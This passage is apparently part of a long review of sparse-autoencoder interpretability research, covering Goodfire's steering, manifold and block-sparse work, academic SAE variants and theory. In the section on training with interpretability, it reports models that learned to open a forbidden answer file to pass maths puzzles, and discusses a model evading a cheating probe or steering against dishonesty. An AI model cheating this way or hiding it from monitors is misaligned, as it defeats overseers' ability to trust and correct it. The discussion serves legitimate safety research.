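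Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* reports that steering R1 by changing features from the first token of its response failed, although this works on ordinary chat models. Steering worked only after R1 had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English chains of thought begin with "Okay,", and Goodfire attributes the delay to R1 treating this opening as part of the prompt. As evidence, it found unusually strong activations near the end of the opening, whereas in other models such activations appear at the very beginning of the response.

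R1 also reacted differently to strong steering. If researchers keep strengthening a dog feature in an ordinary model, its output becomes more and more about dogs until it stops making sense. With some features, R1 instead first returned to its original behaviour and then became incoherent. For example, on the question "What is 1024 times 2?", a division feature changed the operation at strengths of 5 to 7, but not at higher strengths up to 10.

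Goodfire guessed that reasoning models learn to notice when they are confused and to correct themselves. This would be a safety problem, since a model might also work around an attempt to suppress dishonesty. But Goodfire had not studied either effect systematically, and its published evidence is a small set of examples. In the same post, it wrote that SAEs do not solve the main problem of mechanistic interpretability, though it still considered them a central tool.

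### Genomes and personal data

Goodfire's best case for SAEs comes from models of biology, where researchers often don't know which concepts to look for. *Interpreting Evo 2*, which Goodfire published in February 2025, describes an SAE trained on the activations of Evo 2, the Arc Institute's model of DNA sequences. The SAE had features that matched known parts of genomes, such as protein-coding regions, although neither it nor Evo 2 was given labels for these regions. These matches are a sensible check, but they don't show that the SAE can discover something new.

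In January 2026, Wang and colleagues reported a new class of candidate markers for Alzheimer's disease. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) count this finding among the successes of SAEs. The markers will be useful only if they hold up in new patients.

In October 2025, Goodfire described deploying SAE probes to detect personal information at Rakuten, a Japanese internet company that had been an early partner for Ember. This project is closer to the tasks on which Google DeepMind tested SAEs.

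A deployment shows that a detector was good enough for the customer, but not that it needed a dictionary. Showing that would require the SAE probe to beat a probe trained on the same examples using raw activations, and Kantamneni and colleagues had found no such advantage on average. In the podcast *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, Goodfire's Myra Deng and Mark Bissell discuss why SAE features sometimes do worse than classifiers on raw activations at tasks such as detecting hallucinations.

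### Concepts that lie on curves

Goodfire's researchers came to believe that many of these weaknesses arise because an SAE gives every feature a single straight direction, while models represent many concepts as smooth curves or surfaces, called manifolds. In a follow-up on Evo 2, for instance, they reported that the model arranges species along a curved manifold that reflects how closely related the species are.

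Bhalla and colleagues looked for such shapes in Llama 3.1 8B. They filled a sentence template with different values of one concept, such as the days of the week, and examined the activations at layer 19. The days formed a loop, and colours formed a bowl-shaped surface, with hue changing around the bowl and lightness changing up its side. Moving an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" also changed the model's predictions gradually, so the model appears to use the shape.

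The days of the week show why an SAE would break up such a loop. If the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, two coordinates are enough to describe every day, but most days need both, so L0 is 2. An SAE that gives each day its own feature needs only one active feature at a time. Its L1 penalty is also lower, since one feature has a strength of 1, while the sizes of two coordinates can add up to as much as 1.41. If the dictionary has features to spare, sparsity therefore favours seven separate features, and the dictionary doesn't record that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday.

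Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold.

| Outcome | How the features cover the manifold | Which features are active together |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | A small, fixed group spans the space that contains it | The same group for every point |
| Shattering | Each feature covers its own stretch | Rarely more than one |
| Dilution | Many overlapping features cover it, more than its dimensions require | Changing combinations |

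The ideal outcome is capture, which means that if a manifold fits in a k-dimensional space, the same k features should be able to reconstruct every point on it to within a small error.

#### The toy test and the language model

To find out when capture happens, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. Each activation had 128 dimensions and was the sum of points on a few of the shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features on these activations and varied how many features could be active. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active features. Having fewer shattered the shapes, and having many more diluted them.

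The researchers then trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, with 64, 128 or 256 features active per token, and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they selected the most useful features one at a time and recorded how much of the manifold the selected features could reconstruct together. If an SAE had captured a manifold in three dimensions, three features would be enough. But the reconstruction kept improving as they added many more features, which is the pattern of dilution.

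To represent years, for example, most of the SAEs had some features for the last digit, each active once every ten years, and others for the decade. Reading the label of one of these features would not reveal that the model places years along a continuous curve. The dictionary still captures the curve, but only in the combined activity of many features.

Bhalla and colleagues also tried to put the pieces back together after training. They recorded each feature i as s_i = 1 if it was active and −1 if it was not, and fitted an Ising model, which physicists originally developed to describe magnets:

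p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_{i<j} J_ij s_i s_j + Σ_i h_i s_i)

The number h_i accounts for how often a feature is active overall. J_ij is positive if two features tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for all the other features. A strong value of either sign suggests that two features belong to the same manifold. Negative values count because neighbouring pieces of a shattered curve exclude each other. The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one nobody had been looking for, about the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. But the researchers consider the method a workaround, because features that take part in several concepts blur the groups.

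#### Does this explain the earlier failures?

According to Bhalla and colleagues, manifolds explain several known problems with SAEs. Two SAEs trained on the same model may learn different features because there are many ways to divide a curve. Steering with one feature may fail because it pushes the activation off the curve. Labels may mislead because each feature captures only part of the curve.

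All three explanations are plausible, but the study did not repeat the practical tasks on which SAEs had failed. If harmful intent has a complicated shape, that could partly explain the results of Google DeepMind's harmful-intent experiment, because a probe on 20 features could easily miss some of it. But it would not explain why a linear probe, which uses a single direction, did so well, or why a probe on the full SAE reconstruction still fell short.

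### Giving each feature several directions

Goodfire's replacement for the SAE, published in June 2026, is the block-sparse featurizer. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, gave each feature a block of b directions instead of one. The feature's strength becomes a short list of b numbers, f_g, and the reconstruction adds up the blocks:

x̂ = D₁f₁ + D₂f₂ + … + D_G f_G

The columns of D_g are the directions in block g. In two of the three versions, the encoder keeps the k blocks with the largest norm ‖f_g‖ and sets the others to zero. The third version shrinks every block and drops those that reach zero. The numbers within an active block can be positive or negative, and the loss does not push them towards zero individually, so a single block can represent a whole loop.

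In the days example, one block with two directions is enough. For the second day, its values would be (0.62, 0.78). This vector's length of 1 indicates that the text is about a day of the week, and its angle of about 51° indicates which day. An SAE feature gives only the first kind of information. With b = 1, the method is the same as a TopK SAE except that it allows negative strengths, so the two methods are easy to compare.

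On artificial activations made from known shapes, the best-matching block explained 93% to 97% of the variance in a shape's contribution, close to the maximum of 99%. The best-matching feature in an ordinary SAE explained about 53%.

Nobody knows the true features behind real activations, so Fel and colleagues measured how many bits each method needs to describe the activations to a given accuracy. Grouping directions into blocks saves bits partly because it takes fewer to identify which directions are active. Suppose a dictionary has 3,000 directions and 30 are active. If any 30 can be active, identifying them takes about 239 bits. If the directions come in 1,000 blocks of three, only 10 blocks have to be identified, which takes about 78 bits. On DINOv3, an image model from Meta, descriptions were shortest with blocks of two to four directions. Even when the researchers allowed 16 directions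 per block, the average block made substantial use of only about three.

Curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1, an image model that interpretability researchers have studied for years, illustrate the benefit. Each neuron detects curves within a narrow range of angles, and SAE features divide up the angles in the same way. A single block, by contrast, was active at every angle and recorded the angle as a position inside the block. In DINOv3, another block tracked the brightness of a scene as the researchers moved an artificial sun around twelve different objects.

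All of these results come from image models. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would be a poor match for language, just as SAEs are a poor match for manifolds. Goodfire found strong evidence of the problem in a language model, but its new dictionary addresses it mainly for images.

#### Tests by other researchers

Goodfire published its code, so others could test the claim. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) at Columbia University tested it on 128 artificial features, half straight and half curved. They also grouped the SAE's features after training to help the SAE. The scores are the average share of each feature's variance that the matching block, SAE feature or group of SAE features recovered.

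| Method | Concepts occur independently | Some concepts tend to occur together |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single features | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, features grouped after training | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The main claim holds up, but much of the SAE's disadvantage disappears once its features are grouped. Blocks also have a version of the problem they were meant to solve, because some shapes still split across two blocks even when Jerpelea and Ananthram matched the number and size of active blocks to the data. Their remedy, making overlapping blocks compete for each input, raised the proportion of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90% in the harder condition. On real image models, most concepts were still split among several blocks. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) also reports that ordinary blocks mix unrelated parts of images, and uses labelled objects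 during training to keep each concept together.

Results on steering are mixed. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compares the two kinds of dictionary in a model that controls a robot arm. The task was to make the robot reach for an object other than the one in its instructions while changing as few features as possible. The percentages show how much of an effect these changes had in new scenes, as a share of the effect of replacing the whole activation.

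| Where the researchers intervened | Blocks changed | Effect | SAE features changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's name, layer 3 | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| The image, layer 7 | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| The object's location, layer 23 | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

Blocks needed fewer features than the SAE in two of the three cases, but each block contains three numbers. The blocks therefore changed more numbers than the SAE did, about 6 against 3.5 in the first case and 61 against 36 in the second. The SAE also steered clearly better through the image. Blocks may still be easier to understand, since one block can stand for a whole concept, but these scores do not show that they give more control.

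### What SAEs assume about sequences

Neither SAEs nor blocks take into account that language unfolds over time. An SAE processes each token's activation separately. In *Priors in Time*, which Goodfire published in November 2025, Lubana and colleagues show that this amounts to assuming that features at one token are independent of those at earlier tokens, and that the features' statistics stay the same throughout a text.

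Neither assumption fits a language model. The topic of a conversation persists for many tokens, so neighbouring activations have a lot in common. Activations also become more varied as a text goes on, because the model has more context to keep track of. An SAE has to use some of its limited number of active features to represent information that is predictable from the previous tokens.

Lubana and colleagues' alternative, temporal feature analysis, splits each activation into a part predicted by earlier activations and a part that is new at the current token. The predicted part tends to carry slowly changing information such as the topic, and the new part carries the contribution of the current word. They tested the method on sentences that mislead readers at first, such as "The old man the boats", in which "man" is a verb. It grouped the words correctly where SAEs had trouble.

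Anthropic's turn-averaged SAEs address the same weakness more crudely, since they discard changes from token to token. Fel and colleagues cite *Priors in Time* in explaining why they don't expect blocks to suit language.

### Splitting weights instead of activations

Goodfire's second line of research, parameter decomposition, splits up a model's weights, rather than its activations, to find the separate mechanisms that make up the network. The weights are the fixed numbers that the model learns in training and uses on every input. The parts that the method produces have to add up to the model's real weights, whereas a transcoder only imitates part of the model.

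The version that Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey introduced in June 2025 splits each weight matrix into many simple components:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Each component reads one direction, v, and writes to another, u. There are endless ways to split a matrix like this, so the method looks for one in which each input needs only a few components. For every input, a small additional network estimates how important each component is, as a number g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the component by

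m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with g = 1 always stays at full strength. One with g = 0.6 can end up anywhere between 0.6 and 1, and one with g = 0 can end up anywhere between 0 and 1. The model's output has to stay nearly the same despite these random reductions, while a penalty keeps the importance values low. A component therefore gets a low value only if the model can do without it on that input.

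This approach keeps a central idea of dictionary learning, that only a few parts matter at any moment, and applies it to what a model does instead of what it represents. An earlier version needed too much computing power and careful tuning. The 2025 version was easier to train, but Bushnaq and colleagues demonstrated it on small networks, most of them built so that the researchers already knew the right answer. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which Goodfire published in May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied the approach to a language model. Bushnaq and Sharkey also worked on the block-sparse featurizer, so Goodfire is pursuing both lines with some of the same people.

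### Using interpretability to train models

The largest change came in February 2026, when Goodfire began to present interpretability as a way to shape models during training. It published McGrath's essay *Intentionally Designing the Future of AI* on the same day it announced its $150 million funding round. Goodfire's first product changed a model's behaviour only while a feature was being steered, whereas training changes the weights, so the effect remains afterwards.

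*Features as Rewards*, which came out a week later, describes a way to reduce hallucinations. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers, which a person or program has to judge. Goodfire's method uses a probe on the model's activations to help judge them. If the probe detects that the model is unsure of a claim, the method can reward the model for withdrawing or correcting it.

In November 2026, Goodfire applied the idea to cheating. In *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, a report for TIME, Booth describes an experiment in which models solved maths puzzles with access to an answer file they had been told not to open. Ordinary training rewarded correct answers, and the models learned to open the file almost every time. Goodfire added a penalty whenever a probe detected signs of cheating in the activations, and says that this sharply reduced cheating. In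 early tests, the technique also made models less likely to flatter users.

Goodfire has tested this only on models about 1/300 the size of the most advanced ones. Thomas Fel, who worked on the study, expects larger models to have cleaner internal representations, which would make the probes more reliable. But a model can avoid a probe-based penalty either by not cheating or by cheating in a way the probe cannot detect. A more capable model may be better at finding such ways, and the probe would then no longer be useful as a warning. Checking for this requires a measure of cheating that isn't used in training, such as a record of whether the model opened the file.

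The technique also moves away from dictionaries, since a probe for cheating can work on raw activations. Dictionary features may help researchers decide what to probe for, but the training signal does not depend on them.

### A challenge to the reason for dictionaries

In October 2026, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata questioned whether interpreting models requires dictionaries. He had helped develop the theory that superposition makes neurons respond to unrelated things, but he now argues that most neurons have one main meaning that researchers had failed to recognise.

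Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He thinks it detects a V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face. He explains many other cases by gradual growth. For example, one neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself".

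In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. With newer AI tools, he estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a newer model, he estimates about 90%, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The blogger thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not comparable. Even the comparison within GPT-2 XL depends on what counts as one meaning. A sample of 500 gives the percentage to within about four points, but a broad enough description can make almost any collection of examples look like a single concept.

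Anthropic's earlier evidence supports only part of this argument. Bricken and colleagues found neurons with mixed meanings in models without superposition, which fits Cammarata's view that superposition is not the main cause of such neurons. But Bricken and colleagues' explanation does not require those meanings to have anything in common.

Neel Nanda raised a different objection, that knowing a neuron's main meaning does not guarantee a complete account of what it does, since the neuron could play another role when it is active together with others. This matters most for safety, where a rare combination may be dangerous. Cammarata says he has found similar results in models with trillions of parameters and has promised a second paper with the details.

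## What did academic groups go on building?

Academic groups mostly built new kinds of SAE, each meant to fix a particular defect, such as general features that miss obvious examples. Some of this work began before Google DeepMind's cutback. It also overlaps with industry work, since several of the researchers also published with Goodfire or with Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda. The most closely tested designs improve the property they target, but they do not always do better on other measures.

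### Splitting and absorption

A feature in a small dictionary often breaks up into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which researchers call feature splitting. A mathematics feature, for instance, might become separate features for algebra and geometry. Splitting is often harmless, because the pieces are still easy to recognise. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a Gemma Scope SAE with one feature for tokens starting with "l" and another for tokens starting with "L".

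The same team, from LASR Labs, University College London and Decode Research, also named a more serious defect, feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some of the examples the general one should cover.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption by studying how Gemma 2 2B identifies the first letter of a word. One SAE feature seemed to stand for "starts with S". It was active on most words beginning with S, but on "short" a feature for that specific word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction overlapped only slightly with the "starts with S" direction the researchers had found with a linear probe, but the feature was so strongly active that it added about as much of that direction as the general feature normally did. Suppressing the "short" feature damaged the model's spelling of the word, but had no significant effect if the researchers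 first removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction.

Absorption happens because it makes the code sparser. Suppose "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and "short" has the direction (0, 1). Most words beginning with S give the activation (1, 0), while the word "short" gives (1, 1). A faithful dictionary uses two active features for "short", each with a strength of 1. An absorbing dictionary gives its "short" feature the direction (0.71, 0.71) and uses only that feature, with a strength of 1.41. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but absorption lowers L0 from 2 to 1 and the L1 penalty from 2 to 1.41. The encoder can turn off the general feature on "short" just by subtracting the second coordinate from the first.

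Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial activations built from four features. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but it learned the absorbing solution when one occurred only with another.

They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries, so enlarging a dictionary, the usual remedy for missing concepts, tends to make absorption worse. The true rate is probably higher than they measured, because they counted only cases where the general feature did not activate at all and one specific feature clearly dominated. Because of absorption, a safety monitor built on a general feature for deception could miss a particular kind of deception that has its own feature.

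### Nested and hierarchical dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs are the best-known attempt to reduce absorption. Bart Bussmann, Noa Nabeshima, Adam Karvonen and Nanda presented them at a machine-learning conference in 2025. The features have a fixed order, and the first m of them have to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest, for several values of m:

loss = Σ_m ‖x − (D₁…ₘ f₁…ₘ + c)‖²

D₁…ₘ holds the first m directions and f₁…ₘ their strengths. The features also have to be sparse, as in any SAE.

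In the example above, suppose the smallest dictionary contains "starts with S" but not "short". On the activation (1, 1), its squared error is 1 if the general feature is active and 2 if it is inactive. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the reconstruction error and, when λ is 1, reduces the L1 penalty by only 0.59, so the faithful dictionary now has the lower loss. The drawback is that the full dictionary is trained for several goals at once, and the extra loss terms cannot improve on the best reconstruction it could have reached without them.

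Other groups built the hierarchy in more directly. Mark Muchane, Victor Veitch and colleagues at the University of Chicago used gates that let a child feature be active only when its parent is, so the "short" feature cannot replace "starts with S". Bussmann and colleagues had earlier trained a second SAE on another SAE's feature directions. The second SAE broke a feature for Einstein into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

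In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a University of Luxembourg survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) caution that learned hierarchies do not necessarily match structures in language or circuits in the model.

### Using the surrounding text

Usha Bhalla and colleagues at Harvard presented temporal SAEs at the ICLR conference in 2026. Temporal SAEs add a contrastive term to the loss, which rewards similar codes for adjacent tokens and dissimilar codes for unrelated ones. This favours features that change slowly from token to token, such as those for a topic. Bhalla also led Goodfire's study of concept manifolds.

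Goodfire's temporal feature analysis makes a different assumption, separating what earlier tokens predict from what is new. Neither assumption guarantees meaningful features. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature can be stable just because a text repeats a word, and that an important grammatical distinction can be predictable. They propose testing both methods on texts that independently vary continuity of meaning, word repetition and sudden changes of subject. This would show whether the features reflect what a text is about or only its vocabulary.

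### Encoders that search

An SAE's encoder estimates all feature strengths in one step, which can make the estimates poor when feature directions overlap, as those for "soccer" and "football" do in the Jacobian lens example.

Matching pursuit, an older technique from signal processing, avoids this by choosing features one at a time. It finds the direction d that best matches the activation, subtracts the matching part, and repeats the search on the remainder r:

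r ← r − (d · r)d

In 2025, Valérie Costa, Thomas Fel, Ekdeep Singh Lubana, Bahareh Tolooshams and Demba Ba built an SAE that finds one feature at a time and subtracts it before searching for the next. Once it has subtracted "soccer", for example, nothing is left for "football" to explain. They designed it for concepts that form hierarchies, since a specific concept may become visible only after the general one is subtracted. It is slower, however, because finding 100 active features takes 100 rounds of search instead of one.

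Wenjie Sun, Di Wang and Lijie Hu studied how much accuracy the one-step estimate loses on Gemma 2 2B by comparing it with up to 200 steps of an iterative method. A more accurate search finds better strengths for a given dictionary, but it cannot show that the dictionary's directions are right.

### Scoring features by direction

One of the clearest measured gains came from outside the universities. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026), from Experiential Labs and Tear Labs, changed only how an encoder scores its features.

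The ordinary score depends on how closely an activation's direction matches the feature and on the activation's length. Most modern language models rescale each activation to a standard length before passing it to a sublayer, so length affects the model much less than it affects the SAE. When Naihin and Stambler swapped the directions of activations between random pairs of tokens, the model's predictions changed 219 times as much as when they swapped the lengths.

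Their cosine-scored SAE lets training decide how much the length should count:

score = e^b ‖x‖^a cos(x, w) + offset

Here x is the activation after subtracting the decoder's offset, w is the direction the feature reads, and cos(x, w) measures how well their directions match. The numbers a and b are learned. With a = 1, the score works like an ordinary one, and with a = 0, it ignores length completely.

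The choice matters because only a limited number of features can be active. The SAEs in the study use BatchTopK, which keeps the highest scores across a whole batch of tokens. In this invented example, b and the offset are zero, and only one of the two features can be active.

| | Length | Cosine | Score with a = 1 | Score with a = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 on a long activation | 10 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.55 |
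| Feature 2 on a short activation | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.08 |

The ordinary score selects feature 1, although that feature barely matches its activation. Setting the exponent a to 0.26 selects feature 2 instead. Training reached about that value when all features shared one exponent. When each feature had its own exponent, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

Naihin and Stambler trained SAEs with ordinary scoring and SAEs with a separate exponent for each feature on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, using 65,536 features in each. Both kinds explained about 77% of the variance. The researchers then tested how well the single best feature performed on each of eight classification tasks. Average accuracy over three training runs was 66.7% with ordinary scoring and 81.3% with separate exponents, a gap much larger than the differences between runs.

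Most of the gain came from features that the ordinary SAE had not learned. Only 8,661 of the ordinary SAE's features had a close counterpart in the other dictionary, and when the probes could use only these shared features, the gap shrank to 2 percentage points. Its other 55,789 features produced 86% of their activations on the quarter of tokens with the longest activation vectors. These features seem to respond largely to vector length, though they may also carry information that the eight tasks did not test.

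The gain also has limits. Cosine scoring did 3.5 points worse on sentiment, where length may carry useful information. The average gain on Gemma 2 2B was only 3.4 points, and the advantage disappeared in the deep layers of three models that use an older form of normalisation. A language model judged about a fifth of the features in each kind of dictionary interpretable, so the typical feature did not become easier to understand. The main comparison is between two SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the best feature can match a linear probe on the original activations.

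### Keeping the information that probes need

In Google DeepMind's harmful-intent experiment, even a probe on an SAE's full reconstruction had lost accuracy on unfamiliar prompts. Aniket Deshpande, a physicist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, designed a loss function for this kind of problem. Deshpande's *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that two reconstructions can have the same error and sparsity but destroy different information.

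For example, two texts have the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a probe has to predict 1 for the first text and 0 for the second. The probe uses ridge regression, which penalises large weights and so pulls predictions towards zero. With a suitable penalty, it predicts 0.5 and 0 from the original activations. If an SAE halves the first text's activations and leaves the second's unchanged, a newly fitted probe predicts only 0.2 for the first text. If the SAE halves the second text's activations instead, the prediction for the first text stays at 0.5. Both reconstructions have a squared error of 0.25, but only the first makes the probe's predictions worse.

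Deshpande measures the harm for many possible probes at once. If the rows of X are the activations for n tokens, the matrix

K_X = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ

turns any list of target values into the predictions of the best ridge probe. Here λ sets the penalty on the probe's weights. The SAE's loss compares this matrix with the one for the reconstructions X̂:

loss = α‖X − X̂‖² / ‖X‖² + γ‖(K_X − K_X̂)Y‖² / ‖K_X Y‖² + sparsity term

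Y contains target values, and α and γ weight the first two terms. In the language-model experiments, the targets are random, so the data needs no labels. The loss keeps the ordinary reconstruction error because K_X does not change if every activation rotates in the same way. The rest of the language model cannot adapt to such a rotation, although a new probe can.

Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small, with 16,384 features and about 32 active per token. The new loss reduced the difference between probe predictions by an average of 10.6% to 11.4% over many probes, and the reconstruction error was slightly lower too. The new SAE was clearly better for about two-thirds of random targets, and the ordinary SAE was clearly better for about 9%.

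Other tests gave less encouraging results. GPT-2 was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate with the new reconstructions than with the ordinary ones on a standard task that involves completing a sentence with the right person's name. On Pythia-160M, another small model, probes limited to five features did slightly worse on labelled concepts. The SAE thus preserved more information for probes that can use the whole reconstruction, but did not concentrate it in a few meaningful features. Deshpande did not test harmful intent or another safety task, so it is unknown whether the loss would fix the problem Google DeepMind found.

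### Adding attention to circuits

Attribution graphs made with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) leave attention patterns unexplained. Fudan University's OpenMOSS group addresses this gap with complete replacement models, which replace the MLPs with transcoders and the attention layers with low-rank sparse attention. An ordinary attention head can carry many kinds of information at once. Low-rank sparse attention uses many more heads, but each is simple and moves information along very few directions, and only a few are active on any token.

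Each active head can then appear in the graph as a separate node. In the Aunt Sally example, the graph could show a head that reads from the earlier "Sally", what that head carries to the later "Aunt", and which features at the two positions made it attend there. A CLT graph has only an edge there. Anthropic's attention work could answer similar questions with SAEs, but a complete replacement model also keeps the connections through the MLPs linear because it still has transcoders. However, it also has to imitate attention, so errors in that imitation add another gap to the explanation.

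Researchers usually check a proposed circuit by changing a feature and watching the output, but a successful change can mislead them. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example based on earlier work by Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Nanda. A model represents input A as (2, 0, 1) and input B as (0, 0, 0), and its output is the sum of the second and third numbers. The output is 1 for A and 0 for B because their third numbers differ.

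Now suppose a researcher believes that the direction (1, 1, 0) matters and copies A's component along it into B. This changes B to (1, 1, 0), and the output becomes 1, as for A. The output changes because the copy puts information from the first number, which the model ignores, into the second, which is normally inactive. This creates a new route to the answer and leaves the model's real route untouched, so the experiment seems to confirm the hypothesis when it doesn't. The researcher would have to test the parts of the direction separately to detect this.

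### When can a dictionary recover the true features?

Theorists asked whether training would find the right features even under ideal conditions. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) treat SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders as versions of one optimisation problem. The collaboration, which includes the National University of Singapore and Peking University, assumes that activations really are sums of a few fixed directions, with strengths of zero or more.

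Under these assumptions, a dictionary made of the true features has an error close to zero if it is large enough and the features overlap little. But a dictionary can also reach zero error without containing any true feature.

For example, suppose the true features in a two-dimensional space are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the dictionary has the directions (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Adding the first two with strengths of 0.71 gives (1, 0), and adding the first and third gives (0, 1). The same dictionary also reconstructs every mixture of the two features with at most two active directions. The training objective of a TopK SAE with K = 2 therefore doesn't favour the true features. An L1 penalty would favour them here, because reconstructing a true feature takes a total strength of 1 with the feature itself and 1.41 with the pair of directions. But when features form a hierarchy,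 sparsity can also favour the wrong dictionary, as absorption shows.

Training can also get stuck. Tang and colleagues describe a case with two true features in which one dictionary feature is active on both and always returns (0.5, 0.5), and another is dead. The reconstruction is poor, but small changes to either the encoder or the decoder do not improve it. This helps explain why SAEs have features with mixed meanings, and why methods that revive dead features work.

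Their proofs rely on an approximation suited to much sparser data than a language model provides. Its error is at most n²(1 − S)²C, where n is the number of true features, 1 − S is an upper bound on how often each one occurs, and C is the largest error on any input. If inputs contain at most 0.1 features on average, the error is at most 1% of C. At an average of one feature per input, the bound is C itself, so it guarantees nothing. Language-model dictionaries commonly have dozens or hundreds of active features per token. The ambiguity in the two-dimensional example does not depend on the approximation, but the theory cannot show how common such cases are in practice.

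Tang and colleagues' remedy, feature anchoring, ties some of the dictionary's features to directions that researchers already know. It improved recovery on artificial data and real activations, but it requires researchers to name some of the concepts first, which dictionary learning was meant to avoid.

Experiments on artificial data show that feature recovery depends heavily on the settings. Siyu Chen and colleagues tried to recover 128 known features in an experiment cited by Lamsiyah and colleagues. A TopK SAE found 98.4% of them with K = 20 but only 23.4% with K = 50. Chen and colleagues' own method sets targets for how often groups of features should be active, though nobody knows the true frequencies in a language model. In the experiment, it recovered all the features when the targets covered the true frequencies and 3.9% when they did not.

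### Shared tools

Universities could continue this work because they no longer had to train every dictionary themselves. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope dictionaries are free to download. OpenMOSS released Llama Scope, a similar set for Llama 3.1 8B, and Alibaba's Qwen team released one for its Qwen3.5 models in 2026. SAELens, an open-source library by Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges and David Chanin, provides code for training SAEs, and Neuronpedia lets researchers look up the texts that activate a feature.

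Chanin and colleagues used all three kinds of resource in their absorption study. They tested Gemma Scope SAEs, trained their artificial example with SAELens, and examined individual features on Neuronpedia. Small teams can still train dictionaries on small models, as Deshpande did alone on GPT-2 small. The drawback of this convenience is that much of the evidence comes from a few small or older models, such as Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, for which good dictionaries happen to exist.

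### Did academics follow Google DeepMind's advice?

Academic groups worked mostly on the defects of SAEs, as Google DeepMind had advised, though not necessarily because of that advice. Chanin and colleagues had described one such defect, absorption, six months before the cutback.

The survey gives a rough picture of the volume and subjects of publication. The table groups its 138 studies by their main topic.

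| Main topic | 2023–2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 12 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of dictionaries | 6 | 12 | 10 |
| Methods for studying features | 4 | 13 | 16 |
| Circuits and reasoning | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Safety and alignment | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Speech and images | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Knowledge and retrieval | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Linguistic structure | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Text analysis | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 19 | 53 | 66 |

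Publication did not collapse after the cutback, but the totals don't measure how fast the field grew. Lamsiyah and colleagues selected the studies for a survey of language research, and they date each one by the version they cite, so a 2024 preprint that appeared at a conference in 2025 counts towards 2025. Their selection also includes papers from companies.

The share of studies mainly about designing dictionaries fell from 32% in 2023–2024 to 23% in 2025 and 15% in 2026, as more researchers used existing dictionaries to study something else. Only 8 of the design studies changed how an SAE allocates its active features or sets their strengths, the kind of work that produced TopK and JumpReLU. At least 22 changed the geometry or organisation of the features, for example by adding a hierarchy.

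Reconstruction still matters in this research, but its role has changed. Both Naihin and Stambler and Deshpande kept reconstruction about the same and claimed to improve something else. That is closer to what Google DeepMind had asked for than another small reduction in reconstruction error. However, each group tends to choose the measure that its own design should improve, which makes the designs hard to compare.

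Practical comparisons have a similar problem, because a new method often changes the dictionary, the feature selection method and the intervention rule at once. Lamsiyah and colleagues propose varying these separately, with the same labels and the same tuning effort. They also propose including probes and steering directions that need no dictionary in the comparison.

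## Have dictionary methods done better on the tests since?

SAEs have improved, but simpler methods still beat them when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. On artificial data with known features, the best SAEs find many of those features but make more mistakes than ordinary probes. Dictionary methods look stronger when researchers want to trace how a model reached an answer or find something they can't yet name, but those uses are harder to test.

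Researchers also examined the tests themselves in 2026. They found that several common scores are poor at distinguishing a good SAE from a similar one, or even from a partly random one.

### Detecting known concepts

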